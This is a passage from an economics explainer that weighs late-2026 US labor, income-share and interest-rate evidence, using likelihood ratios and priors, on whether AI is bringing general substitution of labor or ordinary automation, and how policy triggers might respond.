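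That 56% is the network-adjusted capital share. With real data, the calculation continues through the chipmaker's suppliers, their suppliers and so on. The Lab reports the share for electronics and for the sector where it is highest. A share of 100% would mean that no part of the supply chain paid for labor, so machines could produce more machines without workers. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could reproduce themselves. The LessWrong post *AI industrial takeoff* estimates that rate from government tables of what industries buy from each other.

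The supply-chain measure also avoids the problem that AI subscriptions create for the labor share of individual industries. If a call center replaced staff with a subscription, the measure would trace the AI provider's profit back to the call center's customers.

However, a price increase can raise capital's share just as automation would. If the chipmaker doubled its price to $120 without changing its staff or their pay, the server would cost $160 and capital would receive $116 of it, or 72.5%. This concern is realistic because Carollo and colleagues report that the data center boom has raised memory chip prices. Yet the Lab found that capital's share for electronics was flat or falling slightly in July 2026, and that the highest share in any sector was below its peak from earlier in the century. These findings are among the scoreboard's better evidence against an economy that runs without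 labor.

### What interest rates could reveal earlier

Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they could respond to AI before output does. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years or expect AI to cause human extinction, and that either expectation raises real interest rates. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect enormous growth or a catastrophe.

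A small chance of explosive growth would raise real interest rates only modestly. In a simple version of the model, the real interest rate is about 1% plus the expected growth rate, so certain growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%. If investors see a 10% chance that growth will instead be 30% a year for the next ten years, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, the ten-year rate rises to about 4%. At a 50% chance, it exceeds 9%.

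Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The data cover only a few decades, so these 10- to 20-year periods overlap heavily. The relationship can reverse over shorter periods because high interest rates slow the economy. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a worse guide, since extinction risk would lower them while faster growth could push them either way.

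In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real rates have since risen. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that they were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in US ten-year yields since February was in real yields, not expected inflation. By November 16 the ten-year real yield was 2.92%, according to *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026). It had been 2.63% ten days earlier, and expectations about AI are unlikely to explain all of such a fast rise.

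Heavy borrowing could also explain the rise in rates. Robertson links it to bond sales by AI companies and governments, which could push up rates even if the AI investments failed. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. One week is weak evidence, since several forces can offset each other. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell in October, when falling AI shares sent investors into safe government bonds, and then rose on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise rates.

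Good news about AI may not even raise interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

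In the simplest model, such declines mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, but can't tell which is right. AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, or faster growth may make US government debt safer.

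AI could also enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI that automates most labor raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Workers who expected general substitution to collapse their wages would have good reason to save more, so interest rates could move in either direction even if investors correctly foresaw it. The mild score for real interest rates therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

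### How general substitution could be missed

The scoreboards are designed to detect growth that capital drives without more labor. AI could do nearly every task for some time before that growth appeared, because firms would still have to build enough machines and data centers. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, automating every task only doubles output if the economy has as much capital as labor, but increases it elevenfold if capital is ten times as abundant. They also find that the early stages of automation can benefit workers almost exclusively, so capital's share may not rise at first.

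Suppose AI could do any job as cheaply as a person, but existing machines could do only 1% as much work as all human workers do. Suppose also that this capacity doubles every year, displaced workers find other jobs, and each 1% increase in total work done raises output by about 0.5%. Normal growth is 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so growth would have to reach about 3.3% for a mild score and 4.5% for a strong one.

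| Year | AI capacity, relative to human work | Output growth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.5% | Neutral |
| 2 | 2% | 2.5% | Neutral |
| 3 | 4% | 3.0% | Neutral |
| 4 | 8% | 4.0% | Mild |
| 5 | 16% | 5.9% | Strong |

The growth indicator stays neutral for three years even though AI could do every job from the start. A recession could hide the change for longer. If capacity grew by 20% a year instead of doubling, growth would still be below the threshold for a mild score after ten years.

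Labor productivity could also respond late. Nordhaus observes that cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. As long as most work still needs one person, productivity figures will understate how close machines are to replacing that person. In the example above, firms could already be giving AI most new tasks in the first year, so a survey of who does those tasks could reveal general substitution several years before the growth figures did.

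## Combining the signals: the United States in late 2026

People who see the figures before deciding how to interpret them can usually find a way to read them as support for the view they already held. Anthropic chose its method for tracking exposed workers before AI had meaningfully affected jobs, hoping this would identify disruption more reliably than an analysis after the fact. Deciding in advance how to interpret the figures is also useful when a judgment combines many signals.

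### The procedure

1. Give the hypothesis a date and a prior, which is its probability before considering the signals.
2. For each signal, write down which readings would count as evidence and which data release to use.
3. Assign a likelihood ratio to each possible reading.
4. Discount signals that share a cause.
5. Multiply the prior odds by the combined ratio.
6. Name the observation that would reverse the judgment.

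A threshold based on the unemployment rate can mislead. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) surveyed more than 100 economists and other experts, who on average forecast unemployment of about 4.4% at the end of the year. The rate was 4.0% in November. Someone who had decided to count a rate below the forecast as evidence against displacement would have done so here, even though the rate fell because people left the labor force. A threshold for the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs would have avoided this problem.

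The choice of data release matters because early estimates are revised. In its November report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). September's growth would have been above a threshold of 50,000 in one month's report and below it in the next.

A 5% prior means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises the probability to about 15%. A single signal with a ratio of 10 raises it from 5% to about 34%. It would take six independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 to raise it further than that.

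Weak signals are rarely independent, though. Suppose each of the three has a 0.6 probability of appearing under general substitution and 0.4 under ordinary automation, and that a common cause, such as a hiring slump, sometimes makes all three appear or fail to appear together. The table shows how the 5% prior changes when all three appear.

| How often the signals move together | Combined ratio | Probability of general substitution |
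|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.4 | 15% |
| 20% of the time | 2.2 | 11% |
| 50% of the time | 1.8 | 8% |
| Always | 1.5 | 7% |

Even occasional overlap among the three signals removes much of the evidence gained by combining them. If they move together half the time, all three provide little more evidence than one.

### Choosing a prior

The hypothesis below is that general substitution will arrive by the end of 2030. The best starting point for a prior is the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

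The survey described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave this scenario a probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

The rapid scenario is close to general substitution but less demanding. Its robots can "assist" in any home or factory, which falls short of doing all the work there. The economists also expected plenty of work for people in that scenario, with care and service jobs growing to 57% of the labor force by 2050. If about a third of the rapid outcomes amounted to general substitution, the prior would be about 5%. That fraction is a judgment, and a half or a tenth would also be reasonable.

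The economists forecast a smaller fall in labor force participation than the scenario suggests. Their median forecast was 61.0% for the start of 2030 and 58.3% for 2050. With rapid AI progress, they expected about 59% in 2030 and 55.0% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall by 2050 in the rapid case to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, and the rest to aging and other trends.

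The uncertainty around these medians is large. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050, all of which assumed the same rapid progress in AI, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from just under 45% to almost 65%. The top of that range is higher than the actual rate of 61.8% in November 2026, while the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had stopped working.

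The AI specialists' median for the same case was 54%, one point below the economists'. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. That disagreement affects the likelihood ratios as well as the prior. If experts can't agree on what the labor market would look like with very capable AI, few readings can be much more probable under general substitution than under ordinary automation.

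Most of the people Karger and colleagues invited to take the survey did not complete it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. The survey also predates most of the AI progress of 2026, and earlier forecasts of that progress have been too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. This is a reason to raise the prior for cognitive-only substitution more than for general substitution, because a mathematical proof is little evidence that robots can wire a house.

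Some people expect much faster change. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", but he had softened his position by May. The economists and Anthropic's researchers also differ on how quickly the labor share might fall. According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, economists expect rapid AI progress to lower it from 55.5% to 45% by 2050. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it reaches that level by 2030.

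The public is divided too. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* draws on a survey of 10,980 US adults about AI's future capabilities and use, and calculates what their answers implied for the economy. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario, but that scenario leaves out advances in robotics, so it describes cognitive-only substitution at most. AI researchers have longer horizons than Amodei. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 of them in which the median estimate for when AI will outperform people at all tasks was 2047.

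A prior of 30% for general substitution by 2030 is therefore well above what most forecasters would support. Someone could still hold it if they gave little weight to economists' views and expected robots to improve as quickly as language models.

### Scoring the late-2026 readings

The ratios below compare general substitution by the end of 2030 with continued ordinary automation. They are judgments and are not precise to the second decimal place.

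| Signal | Reading in late 2026 | Ordinary automation predicts | General substitution predicts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of job losses | Clear losses only among early-career workers in exposed occupations | Losses stay in exposed occupations | Losses reach most occupations, perhaps only after 2027 | 0.9 |
| Re-employment | Displaced workers find jobs at a normal rate | Near past rates | Falls for office and physical workers | 0.85 |
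| Payrolls and participation | Employment flat, participation down | Depends on aging and immigration | Employment eventually falls, unless wages fall instead | 1.0 |
| Entry-level hiring | Early-career employment 19% behind in exposed occupations | Falls in some occupations | Falls in office work first, then elsewhere | 1.1 |
| Wages | Real pay flat or slightly down, restaurant pay rising | Uneven growth | May rise for years, then collapse | 0.95 |
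| New tasks | No timely measure of who does them | People get many of them | AI does nearly all of them | 1.0 |
| Labor share | Record low after 25 years of decline | Can fall for decades | Falls fast in nearly every industry | 1.1 |
| Scoreboard | Six of 12 indicators above normal, mostly on old trends | Old trends continue | Most indicators break from their trends | 1.05 |

All the ratios are close to 1 because the two hypotheses make similar predictions for 2026. Re-employment, the most direct test, has the lowest ratio. That ratio is no lower because the survey took place in January 2026 and covers job losses from every cause. Entry-level hiring has a ratio of only 1.1 because automation has closed off entry-level jobs before, and remote work may explain part of the decline.

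Multiplying all eight ratios gives 0.92, but two pairs of rows overlap. One of the scoreboard's two strong scores is capital's share of income, which is the remainder after labor's share, so the last two rows together contribute 1.1 instead of about 1.16. The first two rows both show other occupations absorbing workers, so together they contribute perhaps 0.8 instead of 0.77. These corrections roughly cancel, and the combined ratio is still about 0.92.

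The probability of general substitution by the end of 2030 therefore falls from 5% to about 4.6%. That change is much smaller than the uncertainty in the ratios. We should expect such a small change if Korinek and colleagues are right that their scenarios hardly diverge before 2027.

Suppose cognitive-only substitution is added as a third hypothesis, with a starting probability of 15%, alongside 5% for general substitution and 80% for ordinary automation. Falling entry-level hiring in offices, rising restaurant pay and a falling labor share are all somewhat more probable under cognitive-only substitution than under ordinary automation, and normal re-employment is at least as probable. If the combined likelihood ratio for cognitive-only substitution relative to ordinary automation is 1.4, its probability rises to about 20%, while that of general substitution falls to about 4.4%. On these numbers,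 the worrying evidence of 2026 is mostly a reason to prepare for the loss of office work.

A combined ratio of about 21 would make general substitution more likely than not. Suppose employment and real pay in the least exposed occupations both fell for two years while customers bought more of those occupations' services. If that evidence had a ratio of 10, it would raise the probability from 4.6% to about 33%. Evidence that AI was also doing nearly all new physical tasks might have a ratio of 3, after discounting its overlap with the first evidence, and would raise the probability to about 59%. New tasks currently have a ratio of 1 only because nobody measures them quickly enough, so collecting that data would help settle the question more than refining the other seven ratios.

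### How a sceptic and a believer could disagree

Some economists who read an early draft of Anthropic's scenarios thought the extreme one was better treated as a thought experiment. Others, looking at the same evidence, thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

A sceptic could argue that if machines were four years from doing nearly everything, displaced workers would already be struggling to find other jobs. The sceptic could therefore assign a joint ratio of 0.5 to the normal rate of re-employment and the narrow spread of losses. They could also attribute the slump in entry-level hiring to remote work and changes in graduate education, and the record-low labor share to a trend that began in 2001.

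Someone who believes general substitution has begun could reply that firms have barely started using AI agents, so broad job losses should not have appeared yet. Hiring usually changes first, and the gap for early-career workers kept widening after interest rates had started to fall, which might justify a ratio of 1.6. The labor share also fell two to four times as fast in the latest year as it has on average since 2001.

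| | Central estimate | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of job losses and re-employment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Entry-level hiring | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Wages | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Labor share and scoreboard | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Combined ratio | 0.92 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Result from a 5% prior | 4.6% | 2.3% | 10% |

If the sceptic starts at 2% and the believer at 30%, they end at about 0.9% and 48%. Their prior odds differ by a factor of 21, and their readings of the evidence by a factor of less than 5. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from what they believed before looking at the labor market, so arguing over the latest jobs report will not resolve it.

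The sceptic and the believer also each risk inconsistency. Many economists in the Karger survey expected modest growth because past technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to affect productivity. A sceptic who accepts that argument can't also treat the absence of broad job losses in 2026 as strong evidence against general substitution, because slow adoption would explain that absence too. A believer who expects few visible effects before 2027 can't treat the slump in entry-level hiring as strong evidence for general substitution, because substitution that has had little effect so far wouldn't make the slump much more likely.

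They could agree now on what would change their minds. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which scenario is unfolding, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Suppose that at the start of 2029 the economy is still growing at about 2.4% a year, as in the modest scenario, and unemployment among office workers is still around 3%. If both agreed on a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for that outcome, the believer's probability would fall from 48% to about 8%. This would be evidence only against general substitution by 2030. The believer could still expect it later, but would have to say when.

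### False alarms and missed alarms

A recession, inflation or a hiring slump, all plausible concerns in late 2026, could make ordinary automation look like general substitution. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may have slowed hiring because of inflation and high interest rates. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that inflation had accelerated in October and that many Federal Reserve officials were ready to raise rates again in December.

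AI can weaken the labor market without replacing anyone. Rugaber notes that many of these officials blame data center construction for faster price increases. If higher prices lead the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates and firms respond by hiring fewer people, AI's demand for chips and electricity will have reduced hiring. A study could then correctly attribute the weak hiring to AI but wrongly conclude that machines were doing the work.

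Even the direction of a signal can be unclear. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the November jobs report "awesomely strong" even though payrolls fell, because most people who wanted work already had it. If he is right, payrolls fell because employers had few people left to hire.

General substitution could also approach without a clear warning, because data arrive late, wages adjust slowly or adoption lags behind capability. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, real wages in cognitive occupations are only slightly lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, because AI's effect is mostly offset by the growth of about 2% a year that would have occurred without it. Someone watching for a collapse in office workers' pay would therefore see little more than a few years of stagnation.

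In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people use it for only 40% of the work it can do. Unemployment in that scenario is 4.6%, a tenth of a point higher than the actual rate in November 2025. An observer relying only on the unemployment rate would have no reason to suspect that AI could take over much more knowledge work if firms adopted it fully.

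Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose an alarm goes off when unemployment rises by two percentage points within two years. A recession large enough to cause this has a 20% chance of happening, regardless of AI. Without a recession, the alarm has a 60% chance of going off under general substitution and a 5% chance under ordinary automation. Also requiring output to be growing keeps recessions from setting off the alarm.

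| Alarm | Chance under ordinary automation | Chance under general substitution | 5% prior becomes | Chance of missing general substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises | 24% | 68% | 13% | 32% |
| Unemployment rises while output grows | 4% | 48% | 39% | 52% |

The stricter alarm is much more informative when it goes off, but it misses general substitution more than half the time. A government could respond to the looser alarm with cheap, easily reversible measures, such as collecting better data or preparing to pay more unemployment claims, and wait for the stricter one before permanently changing taxes and benefits.

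### Scenarios and triggers

In a speech on November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff drew up for AI's effects on the US economy. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. The table's scenario names are descriptive, and its last column compares the scenarios with the three hypotheses.

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment | Consistent with |
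|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Above average | Near its full-employment level | Ordinary automation |
| Displacement | Above average | Above its full-employment level | Any of the three hypotheses |
| Disappointment | Slows after AI investments and share prices fall | Rises | Ordinary automation with a recession |

Warsh called these illustrations, not forecasts. He added that many other outcomes were possible, and that the one that will prove most accurate was probably among them (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He also thought that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively" (Inquisitr, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*).

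Unemployment rises both when AI displaces workers and when it disappoints investors, so telling the two apart requires growth figures. Using both measures would prevent the mistake of treating displacement with lower interest rates, which can help an economy recover from a collapse in investment but can't restore demand for work that machines do more cheaply. Even together, though, the two measures don't distinguish general substitution from ordinary automation. High growth with high unemployment could mean a difficult few years in which office workers retrain as nurses and electricians, or it could mean that machines will soon do those jobs too.

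Anthropic ties its policy proposals more directly to an indicator. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June recommends different measures at three levels of AI-driven disruption:

- **About 5% unemployment:** investment accounts for all Americans, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and training grants.
- **About 10%:** longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used up theirs, and regulations or incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers.
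- **Above historical peaks:** lasting income support, with new taxes and ways of sharing AI's gains that Anthropic is still studying.

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because it is familiar, regularly measured and a direct indicator of the labor market's health. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share.

An unemployment trigger is a poor test of the hypotheses. Annual US unemployment reached almost 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, so an ordinary recession could bring it close to the middle level. If that recession happened because AI had disappointed investors, regulations to slow AI adoption would address a problem the economy didn't have. But under general substitution, wages could fall far enough to keep most people employed, and unemployment might never reach 10%.

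Even the lowest level is ambiguous, because unemployment in November 2026 could have been about 5% instead of 4.0% if participation had not fallen. The trigger can therefore be met or missed depending on whether people without jobs keep looking for work.

The trigger is easier to defend as a way to decide how much help to provide. Someone who loses a job needs an income whether the cause is AI or high interest rates, and waiting to identify the cause would delay the help. But Anthropic acknowledges that a temporary shock and a lasting fall in demand for labor need different policies, and that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting decline. For instance, tax credits for firms that retain workers can protect jobs until demand recovers, but in a lasting decline they would tie people's incomes more closely to work as it became scarcer.

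A second trigger could address this. The government would use the unemployment rate to decide how much support to provide, and the re-employment of people who lost physical and in-person jobs to help decide how long to keep it. If electricians and care workers who lost their jobs kept finding similar work during an economic expansion, support could remain temporary and concentrate on moving office workers into other occupations. If they stopped finding it even at lower pay while output grew, the government would have a reason to make income support permanent, even if unemployment was still below 10%.
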